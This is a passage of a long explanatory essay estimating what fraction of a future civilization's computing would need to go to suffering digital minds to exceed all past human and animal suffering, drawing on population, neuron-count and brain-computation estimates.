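# How small a fraction of future computing would exceed all the suffering in history

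## The claim and the quantities it compares

Several writers on ethics and the long-term future have argued that a technologically advanced civilization could use a very small share of its computing to produce more suffering than people and animals have undergone in Earth's history. The claim assumes that a computer running a suitable program could have experiences, including painful ones. Such a mind is called a digital mind, whether or not it copies a biological brain. The claim also assumes that a civilization using the energy of a star could run far more of these minds than the Earth has ever had brains. If the future capacity for experience is a billion times larger than all past experience, then a billionth of that capacity, or less, would be enough to match past suffering, provided the new suffering is as intense as the old. The claim is about what a civilization could do, not how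 likely any civilization is to do it.

### Where the claim comes from

The arithmetic goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who used it in an argument about whether people alive today are simulated, not about suffering. In a draft of *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, Bostrom (2001) wrote that advanced civilizations could run a huge number of simulations of their ancestors "using only a tiny fraction of their resources". The journal version (Bostrom, 2003) has "a minute fraction" instead.

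He assumed that 100 billion humans have lived for 50 years each, that a year has about 30 million seconds, and that reproducing the work of one brain takes between 10^14 and 10^17 elementary computational steps per second. This gave him 10^33 to 10^36 steps for the entire mental history of humankind. He compared that total with the capacity of a computer with the mass of a large planet, which could perform 10^42 steps per second according to an estimate he borrowed from Robert Bradbury. Such a computer could reproduce that entire history in one second using less than a millionth of its power.

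Bostrom's own inputs multiply to between 1.5 × 10^34 and 1.5 × 10^37, about fifteen times the printed range, so at the upper end the planet-sized computer would need fifteen millionths of its power for that second. The draft's total is ten times lower again because it counts only 3 million seconds in a year. Neither error hurts the argument. As Bostrom remarked, even an error of several orders of magnitude would make little difference to it, because the computer would have far more power than it needed.

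The calculation covers only brains. Bostrom thought the surroundings would add little, since a simulator would have to fill in only what the simulated people might notice. The simulator could leave out the inside of the Earth and render distant stars crudely. Bostrom mentioned the simulated people's feelings only in noting that a civilization might forbid such simulations because of the suffering in them. But if simulated people feel what the originals felt, a rerun of human history would contain all the suffering of the original and use almost none of a planet-sized computer's capacity.

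Tomasik (2011, revised until 2019) reached a similar conclusion in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* by considering energy. Life on a planet uses a tiny part of the light its star gives off. A civilization that captured much more of that light could run many orders of magnitude more intelligent computation than biology does now, and Tomasik concluded that total suffering would probably rise with it unless the "suffering density" of the computation was exceedingly low. He did not say how low, which is roughly what this comparison is meant to find.

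The fullest statement of the claim is in Sotala and Gloor's 2017 journal article, *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*. They noted that the universe may one day hold vast numbers of minds, and argued that if "even a small fraction" of those lives were hellish, the suffering would far exceed everything that atrocities, abuse and natural causes have produced on Earth. They called this an astronomical suffering outcome and distinguished it from a "net suffering outcome", in which people with mostly unhappy lives outnumber people with mostly happy ones. The distinction matters here because the small-share claim is compatible with a future in which nearly everyone is well off.

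### Past suffering as a yardstick

Sotala and Gloor were working at the Foundational Research Institute, now the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies how to prevent very large amounts of future suffering. Writers there called such dangers "suffering risks", or s-risks, and for a time defined them by comparison with past suffering. Sotala and Gloor define an s-risk as a risk of suffering that is both severe and astronomical in extent, "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". Max Daniel made the same comparison in a talk that year, published as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017), and changed only "astronomical" to "cosmic". He explained the term using two dimensions by which Bostrom had classified risks, scope (how many individuals an event affects) and severity (how bad it is for each of them), and put s-risks at the far end of both.

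The Center later changed the definition. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, 2016, last edited August 2019) defines s-risks as risks of events that bring about suffering "in cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means relative to expected future suffering. DiGiovanni's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* explains that "expected" suffering is an average over possible futures, weighted by probability, and that only "action-relevant" suffering counts, meaning suffering over which intelligent life from Earth may have some control.

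One reason for the change was that the older wording covered too much. If a happy civilization spread across a galaxy and its members had occasional headaches, the headaches alone might add up to more suffering than in all of Earth's past. The word "severe" should exclude this case, but people often omitted it when they repeated the definition. Readers disliked a term that seemed to condemn such a future as a whole.

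Under the older definition, the share of computing at which new suffering equals the historical total is only a minimum, because new suffering must "vastly" exceed that total. If "vastly" means a thousandfold, the share has to be a thousand times larger, which may still be minute. The small-share claim gives no such minimum for the revised definition, which compares new suffering with the suffering expected in the future. If expected future suffering is a million times that of the past, an event that added ten times the historical total would amount to a hundred-thousandth of the suffering already expected, and would hardly qualify.

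Both versions are still in use. *S-risks*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes the field as work against "vastly more suffering than has existed on Earth so far", but notes that many people who use the term have in mind something worse than human extinction, which is a much stronger condition than exceeding past suffering. Althaus and Gloor illustrate the difference with an event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10^35 happy ones. They count it as an s-risk, though the unhappy are one in ten billion and the future as a whole has not lost its potential. In recent academic ethics, Knutsson's *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (2025) weighs suffering on an astronomical scale against extinction and other disasters. The claim uses past suffering as its yardstick, though whether that is a good yardstick for any of this is open to doubt.

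### The units

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. 10^6 is a 1 followed by six zeros, or a million, and 10^-6 is a millionth. Differences between numbers written this way are easy to underestimate. For example, 10^42 is a million times as large as 10^36.

An operation is one elementary step of computation. The most common kind in these estimates is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic step, such as an addition, on decimal numbers. Authors often use different units without distinguishing them. In one paragraph, Bostrom cites a figure in "instructions" per second, another in "operations" and a third in "logical operations". Adding two decimal numbers takes many logical operations on single bits, so a comparison that mixes these units can be wrong by an order of magnitude or more, even if its other assumptions are sound.

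Operations measure an amount of computing, and operations per second measure its rate. Energy and power are related in the same way. A watt is one joule per second, so a 100-watt lamp uses about 3 × 10^9 joules in a year. Using a millionth of a machine's capacity for one second takes the same number of operations as using three parts in a hundred trillion of its capacity for a year. A writer can therefore make the fraction smaller by choosing a longer period, so any figure for it needs to state the period.

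Multiplying the available power by the number of operations the hardware performs per joule gives the operations per second. Dividing that by the operations per second that one mind needs gives the number of minds that can run at once. The computing budget is the computation that a stated power source supports over a stated time.

### The break-even fraction

The break-even fraction, f, is the share of a computing budget at which new suffering would equal the historical total. It depends on five quantities, listed here with made-up example values.

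| Symbol | Meaning | Unit | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H | all past experience | mind-years | 1,000 |
| s | share of that time spent suffering | none | 0.1 |
| K | minds the whole budget can run at once | minds | 10,000 |
| T | how long they run | years | 10 |
| r | intensity of the new suffering relative to the old | none | 1 |

A mind-year is one year in the life of one mind. Past suffering is then H × s, counted in mind-years of suffering at its average historical intensity. The budget can supply K × T mind-years of new experience. If a share f of it goes to minds that do nothing but suffer, at r times the old intensity, the new suffering comes to f × K × T × r. Setting the two amounts equal and solving for f gives

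f = (H × s) / (K × T × r)

In the example, a world's whole past consists of ten people who each lived a hundred years and suffered for a tenth of that time. That makes 1,000 mind-years of experience, 100 of them suffering. Their successors have a 1,000-watt power supply and hardware that performs 100 operations per joule, which gives 100,000 operations per second. Each mind needs 10 operations per second, so this is enough to run 10,000 minds, or 100,000 mind-years over ten years. The break-even fraction is 100 / 100,000, or one in a thousand, so ten of the 10,000 minds suffering for the whole decade would match all the past suffering.

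Each quantity changes the answer in proportion. If the new suffering is twice as intense as the old, five minds are enough. If the machines run for one year instead of ten, a hundred minds are needed. If the minds suffer only half the time, r has to be an average over their whole running time, which halves r and doubles f. An f above 1 would mean that the budget could not produce as much suffering as the past contains, even if all of the budget went to that.

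Errors multiply in the same way. If H, K and r might each be wrong by two orders of magnitude in either direction, f might be wrong by six if all three errors push it in the same direction. An error that large would make most estimates useless, but its importance here depends on how small the estimate of f is. If the estimate is 10^-15 and is six orders of magnitude too low, the true fraction is still only a billionth.

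The share s is probably the hardest of the five quantities to measure, because nobody has a record of how much of past life was suffering, and people disagree about where discomfort ends and suffering begins. Setting s = 1 avoids this problem by counting every past moment, including play and dreamless sleep, as a moment of average suffering. This assumption is false, but it overstates past suffering and therefore the fraction needed to match it. In the example, s = 1 raises f from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, so the true figure is at most one in a hundred. This ceiling holds only for a given H. If the count of past minds leaves out most animals, setting s = 1 does not correct the omission.

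Setting s = 1 also describes the case in Bostrom's sum, in which a civilization reruns history exactly. To reproduce the suffering, it would have to run all H mind-years, the pleasant ones as well as the terrible ones. A smaller s applies to a civilization that runs only the suffering.

The formula is short partly because it leaves a good deal out. H, K and T are, at least in principle, empirical quantities that depend on population history, how brains work and what engineers can build. H and K must also be in the same unit. This is simple when all the minds are human, but a year of an ant's life is not obviously one mind-year, so a total that includes animals needs another measure, such as the neuron-year (one year of one living nerve cell).

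The difficulty with r is philosophical. If programs feel nothing, r is zero and no share of any computing budget would match past suffering. Bostrom instead assumed substrate-independence, the view that a mind's experiences depend on the structure of the computation and not on the material that carries it out. On this view, a sufficiently detailed copy of a brain's processing in silicon would be conscious. DiGiovanni describes the idea that digital minds might suffer as philosophically controversial. Even someone who accepts it has to decide whether two identical copies of a mind in pain count twice in K, and whether a mind running at a thousand times human speed experiences a thousand years of suffering in one year.

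The formula also adds suffering across individuals. It treats a thousand people in pain for a year as equal to one person in the same pain for a thousand years, or to one person in pain a thousand times as intense for a year, if such pain is possible. Adding harms to different individuals into one total is called aggregation, and it is a moral premise that some philosophers reject. That exceeding the historical total matters, given how much else the same civilization might contain, is a further moral premise.

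## How much human and animal experience the past contains

Demographers can estimate the human part of H, the total of past experience, to within about a factor of two. The animal part is far larger, and it depends more on what one decides to count than on any census.

### Human life-years

The usual estimate of how many people have ever been born is 117 billion. It comes from the Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?*, for which two demographers chose population figures for a series of dates and assumed a birth rate for each period in between. But counting births doesn't measure experience, since a life of 75 years contains about three times as much of it as a life of 25. *The scope of human experience*, a research note by Fabiano and Clare for the book *What We Owe the Future*, therefore multiplies the births in each period by the life expectancy of the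 time. Fabiano and Clare used life expectancies of 35.5 years for early hunter-gatherers (extrapolated from modern ones), 20 for the first farmers, 28 for the Roman era and 73 for today, and averaged these to fit the Bureau's periods.

| Period | Births (billion) | Life expectancy | Life-years, Fabiano and Clare (billion) | Life-years, births ÷ birth rate (billion) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
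| 190,000–50,000 BC | 7.9 | 35.5 | 279 | 98 |
| 50,000–8000 BC | 1.1 | 34.6 | 39 | 14 |
| 8000 BC–AD 1 | 46.0 | 26.3 | 1,211 | 575 |
| AD 1–1200 | 26.6 | 28.0 | 745 | 443 |
| 1200–1650 | 12.8 | 29.8 | 381 | 213 |
| 1650–1750 | 3.2 | 34.5 | 109 | 63 |
| 1750–1850 | 4.0 | 31.0 | 125 | 101 |
| 1850–1900 | 2.9 | 30.3 | 88 | 73 |
| 1900–1950 | 3.4 | 40.0 | 136 | 98 |
| 1950–2020 | 8.9 | 62.5 | 554 | 341 |
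| Total | 116.8 | | 3,666 | about 2,020 |

Their total is 3.67 trillion life-years. It is probably too high by a factor of nearly two, and the last column shows why. (That column divides the Bureau's births by the Bureau's birth rates, except after 1950, where it multiplies average population by time.)

In a population that hardly grows, the number of births in a year equals the population divided by life expectancy. Multiplying births by life expectancy therefore gives the total years lived, or life-years, but only if the two figures are consistent. The Population Reference Bureau assumed 80 births a year per thousand people until AD 1, which implies an average life of twelve and a half years. Fabiano and Clare thought this implausibly short and used 26 to 35 years instead, but they kept the Bureau's birth numbers, which fit only the shorter lives. Their total of 1.2 trillion life-years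 between 8000 BC and AD 1 would require an average population of about 150 million. In the Bureau's figures, the population rose from 5 million to 300 million over those 8,000 years, and at a steady growth rate it would have averaged 72 million.

Random Lives' *How many people have ever lived?* (2026) attempts to redo the whole count. It found no documented population that sustained a life expectancy of 10 to 12 years, as the familiar figure assumes. Census papyri from Roman Egypt suggest 20 to 25 years, and skeletons from medieval Japan suggest 24. Assuming 24 years for farmers and 30 for foragers lowers the number of births to 66 billion, with a plausible range of 54 to 83 billion. Dividing those births by the matching birth rates gives about 1.8 trillion life-years. The number of people who have ever lived may therefore be little more than half the familiar figure, but the total number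 of years they lived barely changes because longer lives offset the fewer births.

The other published totals make sense once one knows how they were calculated. *A timeline of human experience* adds up the world's population year by year and gets 1.7 trillion. The science writer Georgia Ray uses the same method on Eukaryote Writes Blog, starting in 50,000 BC, and gets 1.65 trillion. Fabiano and Clare also tried the Bureau's short lifespans and got 2.5 trillion. Both of their totals include years that people now alive have yet to live. For 7.8 billion people aged 30 on average, those years come to about 0.3 trillion, and subtracting them from the 2.5 trillion leaves 2.2 trillion years actually lived. *A timeline of human experience* also quotes 3.2 trillion from David Bieber and attributes the gap to differences in method and assumptions. No plausible population curve yields that much, so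 Bieber may also have multiplied too many births by realistic lifespans.

Another check is the date by which half of all human experience so far had occurred. Adding up populations puts it around the year 1300. In the table by Fabiano and Clare it falls around AD 500, as one would expect if the table gives the ancient periods too much weight.

Smaller errors remain. The Bureau lists only 1.1 billion births between 50,000 and 8000 BC, but a population growing steadily from 2 million to 5 million over those 42,000 years would have had about 11 billion at the stated birth rate. The lower figure appears to be left over from an earlier version of the table, which started with two people in 50,000 BC. Correcting it adds about 0.12 trillion life-years. The total also depends on how the population is assumed to change between the listed dates. From the Bureau's 2011 figures, Scientific American's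 *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* derives 93 billion births by assuming exponential growth between dates, and more than 140 billion by using the simple average of the populations at each pair of successive dates. Moving the start date from 200,000 to 300,000 years ago would add only about a billion births, because early populations were so small.

The best single estimate is therefore about 2 trillion life-years. Using 3.67 trillion instead is safe in the calculations below, because it errs in the same direction as setting s = 1.

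### Counting neurons

The neuron-year is the only unit common to people and animals in which anyone has calculated a total. In *How many neurons are there?* (Eukaryote Writes Blog, 2018), Ray estimated how many animals are alive in each large or very numerous group, then multiplied that by the number of neurons in a species where someone had counted them.

| Group | Animals alive | Neurons in each | Neurons in the group |
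| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nematodes | 4 × 10^20 to 2.5 × 10^21 | 302 | 1.2 to 7.7 × 10^23 |
| Soil arthropods | 10^19 | 5,800 for most | 0.6 to 2 × 10^23 |
| Fish | up to 2.8 × 10^16 | 5 million in the smallest | 0.4 to 1.5 × 10^23 |
| Amphibians and reptiles | 2 × 10^11 to 2 × 10^14 | 11 million | up to 2.2 × 10^21 |
| Copepods and similar plankton | 8 × 10^18 | a few hundred | 1.6 × 10^21 |
| Krill | 10^15 | 960,000 | 1 × 10^21 |
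| Humans | 7.3 × 10^9 | 86 billion | 6.3 × 10^20 |
| Wild mammals | 10^11 to 10^12 | 490 million | 0.5 to 4.9 × 10^20 |
| Wild birds | 2 to 4 × 10^11 | 226 million | 7 × 10^19 |

Nematodes are roundworms, most of them about a millimetre long. A study of 12 sites found an average of 9,919 nematodes per kilogram of dry soil in the top 10 centimetres. Ray doubled this to allow for deeper soil, scaled it up to the world's land area and added 9 × 10^19 from surveys of the ocean floor. The upper end of the range is based on older reports of "several million" nematodes per square metre of land and sea floor. The neuron count is the most certain number in the whole calculation, because the laboratory worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has exactly 302 neurons.

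Ray took the number of soil arthropods, mostly mites and springtails (tiny wingless relatives of insects), from the literature. Ray assumed that 1 to 5 percent of them are larger insects with as many neurons as a fruit fly, 100,000 to 200,000, and that the rest have 5,800 each. Nobody has counted a springtail's neurons, so the 5,800 is Tomasik's guess, scaled down from the fruit fly in proportion to body size.

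The fish estimate starts from an acoustic survey that put the total weight of fish in the world's oceans at 10 billion tons. Ray allotted about a tenth of that to the species people catch, assuming their populations were ten times the annual catch, and estimated brain sizes from a known relation between body mass and brain mass. The lower bound assumes the remaining fish have the same mix of sizes as the catch, while the upper bound assumes they are all bristlemouths, deep-water fish that weigh a third of a gram and have about as many neurons as a zebrafish.

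These add up to between 3 × 10^23 and 10^24 neurons alive now. Nematodes, soil arthropods and fish each contribute a large share, and everything else contributes about one percent. The total in the body of the same article is 1 to 3 × 10^24, apparently because of an error. Its upper figure for nematodes, 2.73 × 10^24, would be correct at 302 neurons each if the ocean floor held a hundred times as many nematodes as Ray reports. The lower totals match the inputs.

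On these figures, humans have between one in 500 and one in 1,600 of all living neurons, a surprisingly large share for one species.

### Newer censuses

Several of these headcounts hold up well against better, more recent data. *Global soil nematode abundance under current and future climate scenarios* (van den Hoogen, Geisen and Crowther) estimates that surface soils contain 4.4 × 10^20 nematodes, about one and a half times Ray's 3 × 10^20. Its evidence is much broader. *A global database of soil nematode abundance and functional group composition* (van den Hoogen, Geisen and colleagues, 2020) describes the dataset, which has 6,825 samples from every continent, though only from the top 15 centimetres of soil. Nematode density varies so much between samples that twelve sites were a weak basis for an estimate. The mean was 2,671 nematodes per 100 grams of dry soil, but the median was only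 859, and the median in hot deserts was 44.

Estimates of the number of soil arthropods agree almost exactly. *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues, 2023) combined about 7,000 measurements from some 500 sites and estimated 10^19, give or take a factor of two. Mites and springtails made up more than 95 percent, consistent with Ray's guess about the larger insects. The paper's estimate for springtails alone was 3 × 10^18, compared with 2 × 10^18 in *Globally invariant metabolism but density-diversity mismatch in springtails*. Rosenberg and colleagues warn that researchers tend to sample in seasons when arthropods are plentiful, which would inflate the count. The main uncertainty in the neuron total is still the figure of 5,800 neurons per animal, which better counts of animals can't reduce.

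Estimates for fish are the least certain. According to *Target Strength and swimbladder morphology of Mueller’s pearlside*, published estimates of the fish living at middle depths range from 2 to 19.5 billion tons. Net surveys find too few because the fish evade trawls. Sonar can overestimate them because gas-filled jellyfish relatives called siphonophores also reflect sound strongly. *A deep learning-based model for automatic identification of mesopelagic organisms* identifies siphonophores as a major source of uncertainty in the biomass of these fish. Ray's figure of 10 billion tons is near the middle of the published range. The part of the estimate covering fished species can be checked more directly. It implies a catch of about 1.9 trillion fish a year, which is within the later estimate of 1.1 to 2.2 trillion reported in Faunalytics' *Wild Fishes Are Caught By The Trillions Every Year*.

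Ray's estimate for marine arthropods is probably too low. Reducing Suffering's *How many wild animals are there*, a survey by Tomasik, reproduces a 2018 census by Bar-On, Phillips and Milo that lists 10^20 marine arthropods, against Ray's 8 × 10^18 copepods and similar animals. At 300 to 700 neurons each, they would add 3 to 7 × 10^22 neurons, about as many as the low estimate for fish. The same census lists only 10^15 fish, rounded to the nearest power of ten, which is well below Ray's upper bound. For a given total weight, fewer fish means bigger fish with bigger brains, so the number of neurons would fall proportionally less than the number of fish. Neither change takes the total outside the range of 10^23 to 10^24 neurons.

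### Half a billion years of neurons

To estimate past neuron-years, we need to know how long there have been about as many neurons as there are today, and the evidence for that is much weaker. Ray made two rough calculations. For the first, Ray assumed that insects evolved 470 million years ago and that the number of neurons has equaled today's lower estimate, 2.3 × 10^23, ever since, which gives 1.1 × 10^32 neuron-years. This overcounts the neurons of early insects, which took a long time to spread, and leaves out any animals that lived before them.

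The second calculation begins 540 million years ago, when many animal groups appeared within a short time. It varies the number of neurons with the total mass of multicellular life, which Ray read off a published chart. The result is 6.8 × 10^32. Most of the mass in the chart is plants, so the method assumes that animals increased and decreased along with plants. Ray allows for an error of about a factor of ten in either result.

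Vertebrates account for 1.5 to 5.3 × 10^31 of these neuron-years. Fish contribute nearly all of that, and mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians together add about 2 percent. The fish count starts 360 million years ago, when predatory fish had become diverse enough to suggest that prey was plentiful.

Humans account for about 3 × 10^23 neuron-years (3.67 × 10^12 life-years times 8.6 × 10^10 neurons), which is about three billionths of the low total and half a billionth of the high one. With 2 trillion life-years, the share would be smaller still. Humans have roughly a thousandth of the neurons alive today, but their share of the historical total is far smaller because there have been billions of people for only two centuries and billions of fish for hundreds of millions of years. If neurons are the measure, any claim about "all the suffering on Earth so far" is therefore almost entirely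 about animals.

### How much each animal counts

It is unclear whether neurons are the right measure. One human counts as much as 285 million nematodes if we count neurons, but only as much as one nematode if we count individuals. Tomasik thinks neither extreme is quite right and suggests multiplying the number of animals by the square root of their brain size. His example compares humans with small land mammals, which are about a hundred times as numerous and weigh about a thousandth as much each. Humans would count about ten times as much as the small mammals by total brain mass, but the small mammals would count a hundred times as much by headcount. Using the square root, the small mammals count three times as much as humans.

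The choice changes H enormously. The table below gives every total in human life-years, so a total weighted by neuron count is the number of neuron-years divided by 86 billion. The last two rows are based on the assumption that today's population of about 10^21 animals, mostly nematodes, has stayed constant for 500 million years. The square-root row uses neuron count instead of brain size.

| What counts | Past experience, in human life-years |
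| --- | --- |
| Humans only | 2 to 3.7 × 10^12 |
| Vertebrates, by neurons | 2 to 6 × 10^20 |
| All animals, by neurons | 1 to 8 × 10^21 |
| All animals, by the square root of neurons | about 3 × 10^25 |
| All animals, each equal to one human | about 5 × 10^29 |

The first and last rows differ by seventeen orders of magnitude. Estimates of the number of human births differ by a factor of two, and estimates of the mass of deep-sea fish by a factor of ten, but these disagreements matter little by comparison.

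Tomasik is unsure how much nematodes matter, and with only 302 neurons they are an obvious candidate for having no experience at all. Leaving them out halves the low total by neurons and cuts each of the last two rows by roughly a factor of ten. Mites, springtails and copepods are so numerous that the totals stay large whichever single group is excluded. Counting only vertebrates reduces the total further, but it is still a hundred million times the human one.

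Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has tried to estimate weights species by species. Its "welfare range" is the distance between the best and the worst that an animal can feel, relative to the same distance in a human, and its researchers infer it from behaviour and physiology. In 2023, their median estimate for a honeybee was about 0.07. A honeybee has roughly 1/90,000 as many neurons as a human, so this is some 6,000 times the weight it would get from neuron counting. Applying a bee's weight to a mite would need further argument. If a soil arthropod has only a thousandth of that weight, though, 10^19 of them alive at any time over 500 million years would add up to 3.5 × 10^23 human life-years, which is at least forty times the total for all animals weighted by neuron count.

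Critics doubt that these traits measure intensity. If a bee learns to avoid a harmful stimulus, that may be some evidence that it feels something, but it is less clear why it would be evidence that the feeling is a fourteenth as strong as a human's could be. The estimates also assume that welfare consists of pleasant and unpleasant experience, which not everyone accepts. Rethink Priorities' researchers answer that neuron counts are no better founded, since no one has shown that an animal with twice as many neurons feels pain twice as intensely. That seems right. Neurons can be counted, and counting them gives more weight to large-brained animals, which most people are surest can feel, but neither is a reason to think that intensity rises in proportion to neuron count.

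### From experience to suffering

All these totals measure time spent alive, in any state. To estimate suffering from them, we need s, the share of that time spent suffering, which no one recorded, and some idea of how bad the suffering was.

For humans, we can at least estimate the extent of some conditions. Fabiano and Clare estimate that people have spent nearly a quarter of all human life-years enslaved. (They print "850 million" life-years, but a quarter of 3.67 trillion is about 900 billion, so the figure must be 850 billion.) They assume that slavery began with agriculture, peaked in the 18th century and declined steeply in the 20th. Most of the time in slavery falls before 1200 because nearly two-thirds of their life-years do, although the 17th to 19th centuries account for more than a fifth of the time in slavery and less than a tenth of all life-years. They call this perhaps the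 trickiest of their estimates and describe it as work in progress, since little is known about how common slavery was in different places. If they applied a rate of slavery to the life-years of each period, their overcount of ancient life-years also inflates the 850 billion, and the share is more reliable than the total.

The estimate that a quarter of human life was spent in slavery shows that extreme deprivation was more than a marginal part of the human past. It can't be used as a value for s, because enslaved people weren't in agony at every moment, and a free person with an abscessed tooth or a dying child might well have been.

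Early death was even more widespread. Random Lives notes that perhaps half of all children died before the age of five. About 56 billion of the 66 billion births it counts came before 1950, so if half of those children died young, there were about 28 billion such deaths. If each followed a week of serious illness, the illness would total about 540 million life-years, or 0.03 percent of all the time that people have lived. Childbirth accounts for a similarly small share. Fabiano and Clare estimate that women have spent 137 to 659 million years in labour, at most 0.018 percent of human life on their count.

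So the worst suffering can occupy a very small share of time, and its weight then depends almost entirely on its intensity. If a week of fatal illness is as bad as ten weeks of ordinary misery, those children's illnesses add up to only 0.3 percent as much suffering as a lifetime of ordinary misery for everyone. If it is as bad as ten thousand weeks, they add up to three times as much. There is no agreed scale for comparing intensities. People can rank their own pains, but a ranking doesn't show how many times worse one pain was than another, and among the dead, only a few who wrote left even a ranking.

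It isn't clear which wild animals can suffer. Tomasik argues that small, fast-breeding animals, if they can suffer, probably suffer more relative to their degree of sentience than large ones do, because dying takes up a much bigger part of their lives. He gives the example of dust mites. A female lives 70 days at most and lays 60 to 100 eggs. In a stable population, all but two of the offspring die before they reproduce, perhaps painfully. An animal that lives for one day and takes an hour to die spends 4 percent of its life dying, while a person who lives 70 years and takes a month to die spends about 0.1 percent.

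Neuron-years don't reflect the number of deaths. Ray chose the unit because it doesn't depend on lifespan, which in nematodes alone ranges from three days to fifteen years. A thousand mites that each live one day contribute as many neuron-years as one mite that lives a thousand days, despite a thousand times as many deaths. If the 10^19 arthropods in the soil live ten weeks on average, which is only a guess, about 1.6 trillion of them die every second, more than ten times the number of humans who have ever died.

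Those deaths may not all be painful, or even felt. Many animals that die young die as eggs or as larvae with very few working neurons, and a mite that a predator swallows whole may not have time to suffer much. A high death rate also doesn't show that the survivors' lives are bad. If most of the young feel nothing, the argument from wasted offspring is much weaker, and the suffering in nature would consist mainly of hunger, parasites, cold and injury among animals that live long enough to feel them. No one has measured how much of their lives animals spend in these conditions, even for the vertebrates whose capacity for pain is least in doubt.

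## What it costs to run a mind, in operations and in watts

To work out how many minds a given amount of computing power could run, we need to know how much one mind uses. We can't measure this directly in a brain, because brains don't do arithmetic on decimal numbers. Every estimate has to convert what neurons do into computer operations, and the published figures for a human brain range from 10^13 to 10^30 operations per second. The brain's power use is much less uncertain, at about 20 watts, and it can replace the operation count for part of the argument.

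### Retinas, synapses and 10^15

The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina, a piece of nervous tissue that engineers already understood. The retina sharpens the contrast of an image, and a computer can do the same job in a known number of operations. Scaling that number up to the whole brain gives about 10^14 operations per second. This assumes that a gram of cortex does about as much computing as a gram of retina, which may well be false.

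Bostrom cites Moravec's figure alongside his own estimate of 10^16 to 10^17 operations per second, which he derived from the number of synapses (the junctions where one neuron signals to another) and the rate at which neurons fire. A brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, so his estimate allows about a hundred operations per synapse per second. Most neurons fire much less often than a hundred times per second. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.5 to 4 spikes per second as typical for resting human cortex and hippocampus. Bostrom's estimate therefore requires either much higher firing rates or dozens of operations for each spike that arrives at a synapse.

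Carlsmith wrote the fullest review, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and consulted more than thirty experts. He puts the most trust in estimates of what a model of the brain's neurons would have to compute. He assumes that neurons average 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, which means 10^13 to 10^15 spikes cross synapses every second. At one to a hundred FLOPs per crossing, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, the range he finds plausible. He gives less weight to scaling up from the retina or the visual cortex, because it is uncertain how many FLOPs would fully replicate what those parts do, what the visual cortex is doing, and how far the retina differs from the rest of the brain. Some estimates based on recent models of retinal neurons are higher, but he gives them even less weight.

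Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do what a human brain does, and that there is less than a 10 percent chance of needing more than 10^21. He trained in philosophy, and he warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures. The experts disagreed partly about where the burden of proof lies. Some start from simple models that have had some success and want evidence that the brain needs more, while others start from the full complexity of a living cell and want evidence that a modeller can leave any of it out.

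*Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues for the low end. It puts the number of spikes crossing synapses at 10^13 to 10^14 per second and treats 10^14 FLOP/s as a very conservative upper bound. One reader agreed with the count but objected that few synapses are active at any moment, so ordinary chips, which are built for dense and regular arithmetic, would run such a circuit quite differently from a brain.

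Carlsmith estimated the computation needed to perform the brain's tasks, which isn't quite the quantity this comparison needs, because a program could do everything a person does by different means and might or might not feel anything. Substrate-independence, as Bostrom assumes it, covers programs that copy a brain's processing in fine detail, for instance synapse by synapse, so anyone who relies on it has to count the operations needed to simulate that detail. They can't use the lower estimate based on the retina, since a program can do the retina's job without copying its structure.

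Later authors have mostly kept 10^15 or raised it. Shiller's *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses it unchanged. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation by AI, converts it to 3 × 10^22 FLOP per year of thought, then raises that to 10^24 on the grounds that brains are unusually efficient. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16, with a hundredfold spread, as a convenient unit and does not claim that this much computing would reproduce a mind.

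The estimate could also be lower. The cerebellum holds 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons and, in Shiller's view, is largely irrelevant to having a mind. People born with only one cerebral hemisphere can live normally. Shiller therefore suggests 10^13 or 10^14 for the parts of the brain that do the thinking. A mind that only had to suffer might need still less, though nobody knows which parts it could do without.

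Digital minds need not resemble brains, and Shiller also estimates the computation that language models need, using the rule of thumb that producing one token (a word or part of a word) takes two FLOPs per parameter. Producing a hundred tokens takes 8 × 10^13 FLOPs for Llama-3, which has 405 billion parameters, and 1.4 × 10^12 for a model with 7 billion. (Shiller gives the Llama-3 figure as 8 × 10^14, which is ten times too high.) If such a system could suffer, running a mind would take a hundredth or a thousandth of the computation that the brain-based estimates suggest.

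### What emulation work adds

A whole brain emulation is a program that reproduces a particular brain's workings closely enough to behave as that brain would. The range from 10^15 to 10^30 comes from a 2008 roadmap for building one, by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom. Nearly all of that range reflects uncertainty about how much biological detail the program must include. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues still called the hardware requirements "radically uncertain" for the same reason.

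Simulating a brain in more detail takes more computation. The simplest common model treats a neuron as a leaky container that fills with charge, fires at a threshold and resets. It takes 4 to 40 FLOPs per neuron per millisecond, or about 3 × 10^14 to 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s for 86 billion neurons. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the channels that let sodium and potassium through the cell membrane, can take more than a thousand FLOPs per neuron per millisecond, which brings the total to about 10^17 FLOP/s. Splitting each neuron into compartments, so that its branches can do some processing of their own, multiplies this again. Simulating individual atoms takes so much computation that Zanichelli and colleagues consider it unrealistic for even a single neuron over any useful length of time.

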